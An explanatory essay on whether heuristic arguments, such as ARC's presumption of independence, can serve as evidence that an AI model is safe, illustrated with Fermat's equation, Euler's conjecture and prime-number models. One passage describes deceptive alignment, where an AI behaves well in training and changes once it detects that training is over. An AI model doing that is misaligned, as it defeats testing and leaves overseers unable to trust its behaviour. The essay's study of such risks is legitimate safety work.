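# How reliable are heuristic arguments, short of proof, as evidence that an AI model is safe?

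## What a heuristic argument is and why it might serve as safety evidence

A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by reasoning from its definition, as a proof would, but relies on at least one unproved assumption. Usually the assumption is that two things with no known connection are independent. Mathematicians have reasoned about prime numbers this way for a century, and physicists reason similarly when they treat the molecules of a gas as moving independently. The result is a definite estimate that a later argument can overturn. PrimePages' *heuristic argument*, an entry in an online glossary about primes, calls such arguments "at best, educated guesses".

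In 2022 three researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what their operators intend, posed the problem of turning this informal practice into something a computer could carry out. They were mainly interested in neural networks. A network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, completely determine its behaviour, just as the definition of a prime determines which numbers are prime. In both cases there are too many consequences to check one by one. A heuristic argument about the weights might give an estimate of how often the network will fail, even if failures are too rare to find with any feasible number of tests.

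### The presumption of independence

If two events are independent, the probability that both happen is the product of their individual probabilities, but often nobody can establish whether they are independent. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, use "presumption of independence" to mean multiplying anyway and revising the result if a connection is found. For two uncertain quantities X and Y, the same policy estimates the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. They defend it modestly, arguing that someone who must give an estimate has no reason to guess a positive correlation rather than a negative one.

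The rule comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who stated two versions of it in 2012. In the basic version, events with no obvious reason to be strongly correlated should behave as if they were independent. The advanced version covers events that have one obvious connection and no other suspected one. Once that connection is held fixed, the events should behave as if they were independent. For example, two colleagues who commute on the same train tend to be late on the same days, but on days when the train is punctual, their delays may be unrelated. A correction is a revision someone makes to an estimate after noticing such a dependence.

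The rule can make an impossible calculation manageable. Christiano and colleagues imagine 15 perfectly elastic balls at random positions on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction, and ask how likely it is that most of them will be on the left half after 20 seconds. Describing the table takes 60 numbers, two for position and two for velocity for each ball, and the exact distribution over those numbers soon becomes too complicated to write down. If different balls are independent, we only need to track one distribution over the four numbers for a single ball, treating collisions as random changes in velocity. This gives an answer of almost exactly 50 per cent. The amount of computation does not grow with the number of balls, so the same method would work for 10²⁰ gas molecules.

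A second example from the paper is small enough to check by hand. A boolean circuit takes inputs that are each 0 or 1 and passes them through simple gates to produce an output of 0 or 1. The task is to find the probability that the output is 1 when every input is a fair coin flip. The following wiring, with three inputs z₁, z₂ and z₃, gives the figures that Christiano and colleagues report:

- An XOR gate, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ, reads z₁ and z₃.
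- Two OR gates, which give 1 when at least one input is 1, read z₁ and z₂ in one case and z₂ and z₃ in the other.
- Two AND gates, which give 1 only when both inputs are 1, each combine the XOR gate with one of the OR gates.
- A final XOR gate compares the two AND gates and gives the output.

If we assume that every gate's inputs are independent, the first XOR gate is 1 with probability 1/2, each OR gate with probability 3/4, and each AND gate with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. The output is 1 when exactly one AND gate is 1, so its estimated probability is 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47 per cent. The actual figure is 25 per cent, because the output is 1 for only two of the eight possible inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

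The figures for the AND gates are exactly right. The error enters at the last gate, where the calculation treats the two AND gates as independent although both read the same XOR gate. Whenever that shared gate is 0, both AND gates are 0 and so is the output. Tao's advanced version therefore first supposes that the shared gate is 1, which happens half the time, and then treats the two OR gates as independent. On that assumption the OR gates differ with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8, so the new estimate is 12/64. This is closer to the truth but too low, because both OR gates read z₂ and so are not independent. When the shared gate is 1, z₁ and z₃ differ, so the OR gates differ exactly when z₂ is 0, which is half the time. Correcting for this raises the estimate to 16/64. No one could have told from the 12/64 estimate alone that a correction was still missing.

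### Chance and overlooked dependence

A heuristic estimate can be wrong for two reasons, and the probability attached to it covers only one of them. Suppose we want to estimate how many pairs of consecutive numbers (x, x+1) are both prime. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Multiplying the two probabilities gives an estimate of N/(ln N)² such pairs below N, by the same reasoning that number theorists apply to twin primes, which differ by two. Between 10,000 and 10,100 this comes to about one pair. Finding none there would not be surprising, because a count that averages one is zero about a third of the time. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty "chance", and its expected size can be calculated from the argument itself.

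The estimate is about 5,200 pairs below a million, and it increases without limit as N grows, so the argument gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs. In fact there is only one, (2, 3), because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. An exact rule like this, which makes impossible something that independence would lead one to expect, is an obstruction. More careful arithmetic would not have kept the argument from assigning certainty to a falsehood, because the arithmetic left out a dependence. Argument risk is the probability that an estimate is wrong for this sort of reason, and it has to be estimated from something other than the argument itself.

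Ignoring a dependence can leave an estimate accurate for typical cases but badly wrong for rare ones. On the pool table, suppose that all 15 balls start out moving almost straight up and down, in separate lanes in the left half. While they keep to their lanes, they never collide and never leave that half. The chance that one ball keeps to its lane for t seconds falls roughly as 1/t, so the chance that all 15 do falls roughly as 1/t¹⁵. The independence calculation misses this possibility because it gives each pair of balls a fresh chance of colliding at every moment, so the leftward bias it finds decays exponentially. An exponential eventually drops below any power of t, so at long times nearly all of the remaining bias comes from the scenario that the calculation ignored. The estimate of 50 per cent is still excellent, but the estimate of how far the truth departs from 50 per cent is too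 small by an enormous factor. Using heuristic arguments to assess rare failures of AI systems requires the second kind of estimate.

### Heuristic estimators

Mathematicians can check a formal proof with a verifier, a program that either confirms the claim or leaves it undecided. Christiano and colleagues want a counterpart for heuristic arguments, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity. They call this program a heuristic estimator. One proof settles a question, but one heuristic argument may undermine another, so the estimator has to weigh them together. It also has to return a guess when it has no arguments.

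They list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have:

- For a known constant, the estimate is that constant.
- Estimates add up: the estimate for a sum is the sum of the estimates. A program that always guessed midway between the provable bounds would fail here, since it could give probability 1/2 to each of four mutually exclusive cases.
- Proofs carry their full weight. If someone can prove that a quantity is not negative, there is an argument that keeps the estimate from being negative, whatever other arguments accompany it.
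- An irrelevant argument changes nothing.
- Repeating arguments or changing their order changes nothing.
- Where the arguments give no reason to think two quantities related, the estimate for their product is the product of their estimates.

In 2022 the authors knew of no estimator that met all six requirements. Their best candidate, which tracks summary statistics called cumulants, fails the requirement about proofs. For example, suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together, is 0.9 for X and Y and 0.9 for Y and Z. Nobody has worked out the covariance of X and Z, so the estimator sets it to zero by default. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square can never be negative. The default of zero contradicts the two known covariances, because two quantities that both follow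 Y so closely must also follow each other.

Merging arguments can cause a different problem. One of the paper's test problems is to estimate the total weight of all round trips through a network that visit each point exactly once, where a trip's weight is the product of its links' weights. One argument improves on a crude estimate by considering the links that leave each point, and another by considering the links that arrive. Combining the two by presuming independence again gave a better estimate than either argument alone for many kinds of network, but a much worse one than the crude estimate when a few links had most of the weight. The combined method treats links as drawn at random in proportion to their weight, and a very heavy link tends to be drawn twice. The trip then leaves one point twice and arrives at another twice, so it breaks both conditions at once. Allowing for repeated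 draws removed most of the error.

A valid argument can make an estimate worse, and Christiano and colleagues do not think any estimator could prevent this. It can happen by bad luck. Suppose we want to estimate the sum of three unknown values, each +1 or −1, and our starting estimate is 0. A proof that the first value is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has doubled the error from 1 to 2. Someone who wants to mislead can also do this on purpose by choosing which arguments to present.

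### Deductive and inductive evidence

The usual way to find a system's average output is sampling, which means running it on random inputs and taking the mean. If a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, it very probably outputs 1 on nearly all of them. Christiano and colleagues grant that this is much more convincing than a heuristic estimate with the same conclusion, because sampling doesn't risk overlooking a key consideration. But they want heuristic arguments to explain why the circuit outputs 1. They call sampling inductive because it involves inferring from observed outputs that some cause must exist, and they call an estimate deductive when it works forward from the circuit's structure to its outputs.

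The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which sampling and purely deductive estimation produce very different estimates. A program takes n-bit inputs, and a crude heuristic argument puts its average output at 0. The program is then run on a hundred inputs and outputs 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average at 1. A purely deductive estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, which is close to 0 for large n, because it corrects the estimate for the hundred inputs that were run and leaves it at 0 for the rest. Only an argument that explains why the program outputs 1 can change this estimate further.

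It would be perverse to rely on deduction alone and ignore samples when forming beliefs about an ordinary program, and Christiano and colleagues accept that realistic reasoning needs both kinds of inference. The case for excluding samples is stronger when the system may behave differently in testing. The Alignment Research Center's overview of its research describes the standard worry, called deceptive alignment or scheming, in which an AI system reasons about the objective of its training, behaves accordingly, and stops when it detects clues that training is over. Sampling assumes that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, which would be false for a scheming system. A deductive estimate doesn't need that assumption, but it relies on assumptions of independence instead.

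### What testing leaves open

Even for a system with no such tendencies, passing every test only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the probability that it passes N independent random tests is (1 − p)^N. This probability is 0.05 when p is about 3/N, so a tester who sees no failures in N tests can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/N. After a million clean tests, the failure rate could still be three per million, and a system with that rate would fail about 3,000 times in a billion requests. Lowering the bound to one in a billion requires about three billion tests without a failure.

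The bound also holds only for inputs like those in the tests. It no longer applies if users send new kinds of requests or an attacker searches for the worst inputs. Heuristic arguments only partly avoid this difficulty. They do not need a supply of samples, but they still need a description of the inputs to average over.

ARC's 2025 post illustrates the potential benefit with a program that inspects a model's outputs and flags the catastrophic ones. The program raises the flag only when three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a flag is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding that figure by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. The smaller number of runs is enough only because the conditions are independent. If they always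 occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher, but measuring each condition separately would give the same results. In the post's example, the analyst knows from the model's structure that the conditions are independent. An analyst who only assumed this would calculate the same probability but have much weaker evidence for it.

Christiano and colleagues place the approach beside two older ones in a small table.

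| | People can follow it | A program can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Settles the question for good | | Proof, as in formal verification |
| Leaves room for later revision | Interpretability research | Heuristic argument written in a formal language |

Formal verification tries to prove that a system has some property. The authors doubt that anyone can expect such proofs even for very simple properties of very small models. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's workings to people, but some networks may not work in a way people can follow. A formal heuristic argument would give up the certainty of proof and the readability that interpretability research seeks. Jenner (2022) writes in *ARC paper*, an outside summary, that such arguments need only be checkable by machine and might be much easier to find than proofs. The argument could be as large as the network and just as opaque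 to a human reader.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a later, more specific version of the plan. Researchers would watch a model during training, record structure as it forms, use that record to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower the estimate. For networks with random weights, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate average output without running the networks on any inputs. Work on recording the structure that training adds is much less advanced, and the ARC researcher concedes that the group does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of that type.

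A reader of the earlier overview objected that ARC had built a large programme on the undefended premise that independence assumptions are the natural terms for explaining a network. The reader asked what the right independence assumption would be for the part of an image classifier that responds to the random texture of a cat's fur, and noted that ARC had no guess. In reply, ARC defended the search for a mathematical notion of explanation but called independence a reasonable best guess that it should not be committed to. It also said that, in hindsight, it had focused too much on lists of formal properties like the six above.

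It also matters whether developers can find a missing dependence in time. ARC's working belief is that when a heuristic argument fails, a better one explains the failure. In 1853 the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev observed that primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than remainder 1, although the obvious heuristic predicts a tie. There is an explanation, but Christiano and colleagues think nobody recognised it for many decades, which is longer than a developer can wait before deciding whether to release a model.

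Number theory has the longest record for checking arguments of this kind. Christiano and colleagues took a random sample from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in the field and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures. That figure measures how often people can construct an argument for a statement they have already been given. Christiano and colleagues warn that, without a formal standard, they cannot say how often an equally convincing argument could be made for something false.

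## Fermat's equation: right for fourth powers, wrong for cubes

Fermat's last theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. *Lecture—Recent Results on Fermat's Last Theorem* (Ribenboim, 1977) credits Pierre de Fermat himself with a proof for n = 4, and in 1995 Andrew Wiles completed a proof for every n greater than 2. For n = 2 there are infinitely many solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5². Mathematicians therefore know the answer for every exponent and can compare it with a heuristic argument's prediction.

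### Counting the expected solutions

The standard argument, which Christiano and colleagues work through in an appendix, fixes a and looks for solutions in which b is no larger than a. The sum aⁿ + bⁿ then lies above aⁿ and no higher than 2aⁿ, a range that contains aⁿ whole numbers. Two kinds of number in this range matter:

- Exactly a of them have the form aⁿ + bⁿ, one for each b from 1 to a.
- About (2^(1/n) − 1)a of them are perfect nth powers, because c has to lie between a and 2^(1/n) times a.

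A number picked at random from the range is of the first kind with probability a/aⁿ, and of the second kind with probability (2^(1/n) − 1)a/aⁿ. It is very hard to calculate how often a number is both, so the argument presumes independence and multiplies. There are aⁿ numbers to try, so the expected number of solutions for this value of a is

aⁿ × a/aⁿ × (2^(1/n) − 1)a/aⁿ = (2^(1/n) − 1)/a^(n−2).

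Adding this up over all values of a gives a constant, which matters little, times the sum of 1/a^(n−2). For n = 2 every term is 1, so the sum grows without limit. For n = 3 the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which also grows without limit, but only as fast as the logarithm of a. For n = 4 it is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays finite, and for larger n the terms shrink even faster. Christiano and colleagues turn these sums into probabilities by treating different values of a as independent too.

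| n | Probability of a solution, by the argument | Solutions that exist |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | Infinitely many |
| 3 | 100% | None |
| 4 | 2.8% | None |
| 5 | 0.14% | None |
| 6 and above, together | 0.005% | None |

Erdős and Ulam (1971), in *Some Probabilistic Remarks on Fermat's Last Theorem*, proved a theorem that makes this reasoning precise. They replaced the nth powers with a random set of whole numbers. There are about x^(1/n) nth powers up to x, so they put each number m into the set independently, with a probability proportional to m^(1/n − 1). Here n need not be a whole number. If n is above 3, with probability 1 there are only finitely many cases in which two members of the set add up to a third. If n is 3 or less, there are infinitely many, and at exactly 3 the number of cases up to x is close to a constant times ln x.

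The theorem holds for almost every random set, but it doesn't show whether a particular set is typical. Erdős and Ulam note that, since x³ + y³ = z³ has no solutions, the cubes belong to the exceptional family that has probability 0.

### Corrections for fourth powers

The prediction for n = 4 was right, but the figure of 2.8 per cent was only a starting point. Christiano and colleagues revise it four times:

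- Checking the smallest case lowers the estimate to 2.3 per cent. For a below 6 the range contains no fourth power at all. For a = 6 it contains only 7⁴ = 2,401, and 2,401 − 6⁴ = 1,105 lies between 5⁴ and 6⁴, so no whole number b fits.
- Multiplying a, b and c by the same whole number turns one solution into another, so the outcomes for different values of a are not independent. If there is no smaller solution, a and b cannot share a factor. Only about 61 per cent of pairs (6/π²) share no factor, which lowers the estimate to 1.4 per cent.
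- Sums of the form a⁴ + b⁴ crowd towards the bottom of the range, because b⁴ is much smaller than a⁴ for most values of b. Fourth powers are also somewhat denser there. A match is therefore about 18 per cent likelier than for evenly spread numbers, and the estimate rises to 1.7 per cent.
- Every fourth power leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 5. If 5 divides neither a nor b, the sum leaves remainder 2 and cannot be a fourth power. If 5 divides exactly one of them, the sum leaves remainder 1, and numbers with that remainder are four times as likely as average to be fourth powers. Leaving out pairs in which 5 divides both, a third of pairs are of this favourable kind. The net factor is 4 × 1/3 = 4/3, and the estimate rises to 2.2 per cent.

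Christiano and colleagues stop there and note that other divisors give similar adjustments in no consistent direction. Some of these adjustments are larger than any in the list. The same calculation for remainders on division by 16 gives a factor of 16/3, which by itself would raise 2.2 per cent to about 12 per cent, while division by 13 gives a factor of 4/7. The estimate of 2.2 per cent is therefore not reliable even to one digit.

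The prediction still holds despite all this, because a constant factor cannot make a finite sum infinite. A short search also removes most of the remaining doubt. Once someone has checked every a up to some limit A, the expected number of further solutions for n = 4 is about 0.19/A before corrections, or roughly one in ten thousand if A is 2,000. After a modest number of checks, Christiano and colleagues are 99.99 per cent confident that no exponent above 3 has a solution, though, as usual, a later argument could overturn this.

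### How solutions to the cubic generate one another

For n = 3, the argument predicts about one solution with a up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. It reaches a probability of 1 only because the sum grows without limit. Multiplying the sum by 0.61 or 4/3 doesn't change that, so corrections like those for fourth powers would not have exposed the error. Checking remainders could not have ruled out solutions either, because 1³ + 0³ = 1³ gives matching remainders for every divisor, even though a solution with a zero in it doesn't count.

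The dependence that matters is that one solution of a cubic equation like this can be used to make others. If a³ + b³ = c³, then

(a(a³ + 2b³))³ + (−b(2a³ + b³))³ = (c(a³ − b³))³.

Moving the negative cube to the other side gives another solution in positive whole numbers that is not a multiple of the old one. The formula comes from geometry. Dividing the equation by c³ turns a solution into a point on the curve u³ + v³ = 1 whose coordinates are both fractions. The tangent at that point meets the curve once more, at a point whose coordinates are also fractions.

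Fermat's cubic has no solution to start from, but the same formula works for a³ + b³ = 9c³. It turns 2³ + 1³ = 9 × 1³ into 20³ − 17³ = 9 × 7³. Applying it again gives 188,479³ − 36,520³ = 9 × 90,391³, and each further step roughly quadruples the number of digits.

A proof by descent goes in the opposite direction, from large solutions to small ones. A mathematician supposes that there is a solution and shows how to construct from it another solution in smaller positive whole numbers. The same construction would then apply to the smaller solution, and so on without end. Positive whole numbers cannot keep getting smaller forever, so there is no solution. Leonhard Euler's eighteenth-century proof for cubes works this way.

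For cubes, any large solution would have to come from a smaller one, so once the small cases have been ruled out, so have all the others. The heuristic argument misses this because it gives each new value of *a* its own small chance of a solution, and infinitely many of these chances add up to certainty. Christiano and colleagues take the link between solutions into account and revise the probability from 1 to 0.

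The physicist Richard Feynman also tried a probabilistic argument for Fermat's last theorem. Cook (2011), in *Feynman Fermat and Picard*, reports that Feynman, in an unpublished paper, put the probability that the theorem was false at "certainly less than 10⁻²⁰⁰", and dismisses the argument as "ultimately nonsensical". The theorem is true, but Feynman's figure can only account for chance, not for the risk that the argument itself is wrong. The same style of reasoning assigns complete certainty to a wrong answer for cubes, so it cannot justify odds of 10²⁰⁰ to one for the other exponents.

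### What an empty search could show

Searching for solutions would have given only weak evidence that the argument was wrong about cubes. The argument predicts an average of about three solutions up to a million, and with that average a search would find none about 5 per cent of the time. Christiano and colleagues say that finding none suggests a mistake but is not decisive. The evidence is even weaker once we account for multiples of a solution also being solutions. If we count only solutions without a common factor, the expected number falls to just under two, and the chance of finding none rises to about 15 per cent.

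Suppose someone had started with a 10 per cent probability that a hidden rule forbids solutions. Finding none up to a million would raise that probability to 69 per cent using the first figure, and to about 43 per cent using the second. Searching further would raise it only slowly, because the expected number of solutions grows with the logarithm of the range. Doubling that number from three to six would require extending the search from a million to around fifty billion.

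Euler's conjecture about fourth powers is false, even though a search had found no counterexample. In 1772 Euler proposed that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers. There are about N³ ways to choose a, b and c up to N, and a sum of size N⁴ is a fourth power with probability about 1/N³. Each doubling of N therefore adds roughly the same expected number of solutions, just as for Fermat's cubic. A rough count without corrections gives a tenth of ln N solutions up to N, so the argument predicts infinitely many solutions, spaced very far apart.

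Searches up to d = 10,000 in 1948 and d = 220,000 in 1967 found no solutions, according to the online encyclopedia MathWorld. The rough count predicts only about 1.2 solutions in the larger range, so even if the heuristic was right, there was a 30 per cent chance of finding none. In 1971 Erdős and Ulam still listed the question as open. They added that, as far as they knew, for every k ≥ 3 there might be only finitely many kth powers that are sums of k − 1 or fewer kth powers.

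Noam Elkies published a counterexample in 1988:

2,682,440⁴ + 15,365,639⁴ + 18,796,760⁴ = 20,615,673⁴.

Elkies also proved that there are infinitely many counterexamples. Roger Frye then used a computer to find the smallest, 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴. Science News reports that a few mathematicians had tried an approach like Elkies's before but had either given up too soon or been trying to prove the conjecture. The heuristic would have been a reason to look for counterexamples instead.

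The rough count was less accurate about how many solutions there would be. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein later listed every solution without a common factor for d below 21 million and found seven, whereas a tenth of ln N gives 1.7. The calculation ignores remainders, which could account for part of the gap. It also ignores the structure that Elkies used. *Elliptic curves and integral solutions to A⁴+B⁴+C⁴=D⁴* explains that Elkies's method produces infinitely many further solutions from each one, much as the tangent construction does for cubics. Dependence among solutions therefore doesn't always mean that there are none, and here the count correctly predicted that some exist.

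The counting argument is also right on average about equations of this type. Zanoli (2026), in *Average density of rational points on quartic surfaces*, considers all equations in four unknowns in which every term has degree four and the coefficients have size at most A. If the unknowns are of size B, the two sides differ by up to about AB⁴, and there are about B⁴ combinations to try. The heuristic therefore predicts a number of solutions proportional to (ln B)/A. Zanoli proved that this is the correct average as long as B is at most of order A², improving on an earlier result that required B to be much smaller than A.

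For much larger B, a few special equations push the average above the heuristic's prediction. The solutions of each equation form a surface, and some of these surfaces contain a straight line. Only about one surface in A⁵ contains any particular line, but when one does, the line has about B² solutions on it. Once B is well beyond A², these rare cases add more to the average than the heuristic predicts for all the equations together. Euler's equation has coefficients of 1 and −1, so a theorem about averages over large coefficients cannot settle what happens for it.

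### Whether the failure for cubes was foreseeable

The expected number of solutions for cubes only just grows without limit, and most of the predicted solutions are far too large for anyone to check. That was a reason for caution, although the expected number for Euler's equation also only just grows without limit, and the prediction there was correct. The tangent construction was a better clue because it shows that the outcomes for different values of a are linked, so anyone who knew it should have lowered the probability below 1. Mathematicians noticed it centuries before Wiles's proof, and Christiano and colleagues think it is much easier to find than a proof of Fermat's last theorem, though still far from obvious. It doesn't show what the probability should be, since the same construction produces infinitely many solutions when the right-hand side is 9c³.

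Looking at many similar equations can give a better estimate. Fermat's equation is the case k = 1 of the family a³ + b³ = kc³, and the counting argument gives probability 1 to a solution for every k. A solution exists exactly when k is a sum of two positive rational cubes, (a/c)³ + (b/c)³. Alpöge, Bhargava and Shnidman (2022), in *Integers expressible as the sum of two rational cubes*, proved that at least 9.52 per cent of whole numbers are such sums and that a positive proportion are not. Koymans and Smith (2024), in *Sums of rational cubes and the 3-Selmer group*, raised the lower bound on the proportion that are not from 16.67 to 31.95 per cent.

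The argument therefore fails for nearly a third of this family at least. Christiano and colleagues call their revision "very distinctive" to a³ + b³ = c³, and say that the naive heuristic is typically correct when it predicts a very small number of solutions. Within this family the failure is common, though their claim may hold across equations in general. Koymans and Smith also show that, if an unproved statement about the associated curves is true, at least 47.92 per cent of whole numbers are sums of two rational cubes. Someone who knew all this, but not the answer for k = 1, should have put the chance of a solution between 48 and 68 per cent. That base rate wasn't available before Euler settled the case k = 1 in the eighteenth century, because these results come from the past few years.

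For cubes, the argument wrongly predicted that solutions exist. An estimate that an AI model will almost never fail is more like the prediction for fourth powers, where the expected number of solutions is close to zero. Predictions of that kind can also be wrong. For example, the perfect powers with exponent 4 or more (16, 32, 64, 81, ...) are about as sparse as the fourth powers alone. In a random set of that density, only finitely many sums of two members would equal another member. But infinitely many such sums exist among these powers, because doubling a power of two gives the next one: 2⁴ + 2⁴ = 2⁵, 2⁵ + 2⁵ = 2⁶, and so on. Excluding sums whose terms share a factor removes these cases, but only someone who had noticed them would know to do that.

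## Counting primes: twin pairs and short intervals

Erdős and Ulam replaced the nth powers with a random set, as Harald Cramér had done for the primes in 1936. In his model, each whole number n from 3 upwards is "prime" with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. This probability matches the true density of primes near n, by the prime number theorem.

Cramér's model predicts the number of primes up to a given limit very well, as it should, since Cramér built it from their known density. The lecture slides *Prime number heuristics* (Ekedahl, 2005) put the expected number of primes up to ten billion at 455,055,615, and the actual number is 455,052,511. A harder test is to predict something that the density alone does not determine, such as how often two primes lie close together.

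### Twin primes and small divisors

For twin primes, such as 11 and 13, presuming independence gives the same estimate as for consecutive numbers, N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, or 5,239 up to a million. This is a little low even if we presume independence, because the formula uses the density of primes near N, and primes are denser among smaller numbers. Adding the probabilities for each n separately gives 6,246. The actual number of pairs is 8,169.

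The shortfall arises because the model ignores divisibility. Half of its random primes are even, and it produces infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes. Pintz (2007), in *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's probabilistic model for primes*, follows an earlier argument by George Pólya and corrects the twin-prime estimate for one divisor at a time:

- If n and n + 2 were independent, both would be odd a quarter of the time. In fact both are odd half the time, because they are either both odd or both even. This doubles the estimate.
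- Independence gives a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 that 3 divides neither number. In fact this happens only when n leaves remainder 2, which has probability 1/3. The correction is 1/3 ÷ 4/9 = 3/4.
- For 5, independence gives 16/25 and the true figure is 3/5, so the correction is 15/16.
- For any prime p above 2, the same calculation gives a correction of 1 − 1/(p − 1)².

The running product is 2, then 1.5, then 1.41, and it settles at 1.3203. Primes above 100 change it by only about 0.2 per cent in total. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood had published the same formula in 1923, after reaching it by a completely different method. Ekedahl compares both estimates with the actual counts:

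| N | Twin pairs up to N | Estimate from independence | Estimate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 8,169 | 6,246 | 8,247 |
| 10,000,000 | 58,980 | 44,499 | 58,753 |
| 15,000,000 | 83,660 | 63,241 | 83,499 |

If pairs occurred at random at the corrected rate, the number of pairs up to 15 million would typically vary by about 290. The corrected estimate is off by 161 and the uncorrected one by more than 20,000. Nobody chose the factor of 1.32 to fit these counts. The same method works for other questions, such as counting primes of the form n² + 1, where the correction factor is about 1.37. For n up to a million, Ekedahl estimates 54,025 such primes, and the actual count is 54,110.

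The method can still give wrong answers. For example, it overestimates the density of primes near n, which is about 1/ln n, by 12 per cent. A number is prime if no prime up to its square root divides it, so the method estimates the density by multiplying 1 − 1/p over all those primes. This gives about 2e^(−γ)/ln n, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577, and 2e^(−γ) is about 1.12. Divisibility by different primes is exactly independent over a run of consecutive numbers whose length is the product of those primes. The numbers up to n make up only a tiny part of such a run, and the resulting errors accumulate. The twin-prime calculation divides one product of this kind by another, and Ekedahl says only that the errors will "hopefully" cancel.

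The heuristic estimate is accurate to 0.2 per cent at 15 million, but nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes. Pintz notes that mathematicians generally believe the uncorrected formula is wrong but cannot disprove it. In 2013 Zhang Yitang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million, and by 2014 other mathematicians had reduced that number to 246. Han (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, an interview in *China Science Daily*, reports that an internal version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reduced it to 186. Su Weijie, the OpenAI researcher who used the model for this, said that a proof of the twin prime conjecture was still very far away.

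### Maier's theorem on short intervals

Cramér wanted to know how large the gaps between consecutive primes can be. In his model, the probability that none of the y numbers after x is prime is about e^(−y/ln x). Such a gap could begin at about x places below x, so the expected number of gaps this long is about x · e^(−y/ln x). This falls to 1 when y reaches (ln x)². Cramér proved that, with probability 1, the largest gaps in the random set are about this long, and he suggested that the same might hold for the primes.

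An interval much longer than this should contain roughly as many primes as the model predicts. For an interval of length (ln x)^λ, that number is (ln x)^(λ−1). If λ is above 2, the probability of missing it by a fixed percentage falls faster than any negative power of x. There are only about x intervals to try, so with probability 1, misses of that size eventually stop and the ratio of the actual number to the expected number converges to 1.

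Most number theorists believed that the primes behaved this way too. They knew that the model was wrong about divisibility, but this error seemed to matter only for questions about particular spacings, such as twin primes. Then in 1985 Helmut Maier proved that the ratio does not converge for any λ above 1. No matter how large the numbers get, some intervals of this length contain too many primes by a fixed percentage and others contain too few. Lipton's blog post about random models, *Goldbach* (2019), uses the phrase "interesting nonsense" for the principle that a statement with high probability in the model is true of the primes. Maier's theorem shows that this principle can fail even when the probability is 1.

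Soundararajan's lectures, *The distribution of prime numbers*, explain the proof by arranging numbers in a grid. Let P be the product of all primes up to some limit z. Each row of the grid is a short interval that starts just after a multiple of P, so all the numbers in a column leave the same remainder when divided by P. If that remainder shares a prime factor with P, that factor divides every number in the column, so the column contains no large primes. The remaining columns have nearly equal shares of the primes.

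For example, with z = 7, P is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. In a row of ten numbers, from 210r + 1 to 210r + 10, only the first can be prime. Of the 210 possible remainders, 48 share no factor with 210, so each of their columns has 210/48 = 4.375 times the average density of primes. A row therefore contains 4.375/ln x primes on average, less than half of the 10/ln x that Cramér's model predicts. Rows of 23 numbers have six columns that can contain primes (1, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23), and they contain about 14 per cent more primes than the model predicts.

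If P stays fixed, the effect disappears in longer rows, because a row of 210 numbers contains every remainder exactly once. Maier let z grow with x. Since P is about e^z, z can be almost as large as ln x, and a row of length (ln x)^λ then has length about z^λ. In 1937 Alexander Buchstab worked out how many of the first z^λ numbers have no prime factor up to z. The count differs from the average by a factor that is above 1 for some values of λ and below 1 for others. Choosing a smaller z changes the exponent, so Maier could get a factor above or below 1 for any interval length. If the rows contain too many primes on average, at least one row must contain too many, and the same holds for too few.

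The effect is usually small. For λ = 2.5, Maier's method gives a surplus of about 1 per cent and a shortfall of about 0.1 per cent, and both shrink quickly as λ increases. The algorithms paper *Faster enumeration of primes* (2026) still begins with a Cramér-style model. It notes that Maier's deviations are extremely small but says they should perhaps shake the reader's confidence in the model. It then discusses a modified version by Granville and Lumley that takes small primes into account.

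The exceptional intervals are also rare. *On Goldbach's Conjecture* recalls Atle Selberg's 1943 theorem that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, almost all intervals whose length grows faster than (ln x)² contain about the expected number of primes. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with the AI system Claude in November 2026. Someone who tested Cramér's prediction on randomly chosen intervals would therefore have found it correct almost every time.

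Similar irregularities occur among sums of two squares, as *Small scale distribution of linear patterns of primes* (2023) describes. The paper also finds irregularities in how often four evenly spaced numbers are all prime. Andrew Granville and Kannan Soundararajan proved that a broad class of sequences must be unevenly distributed either in short intervals or among remainders.

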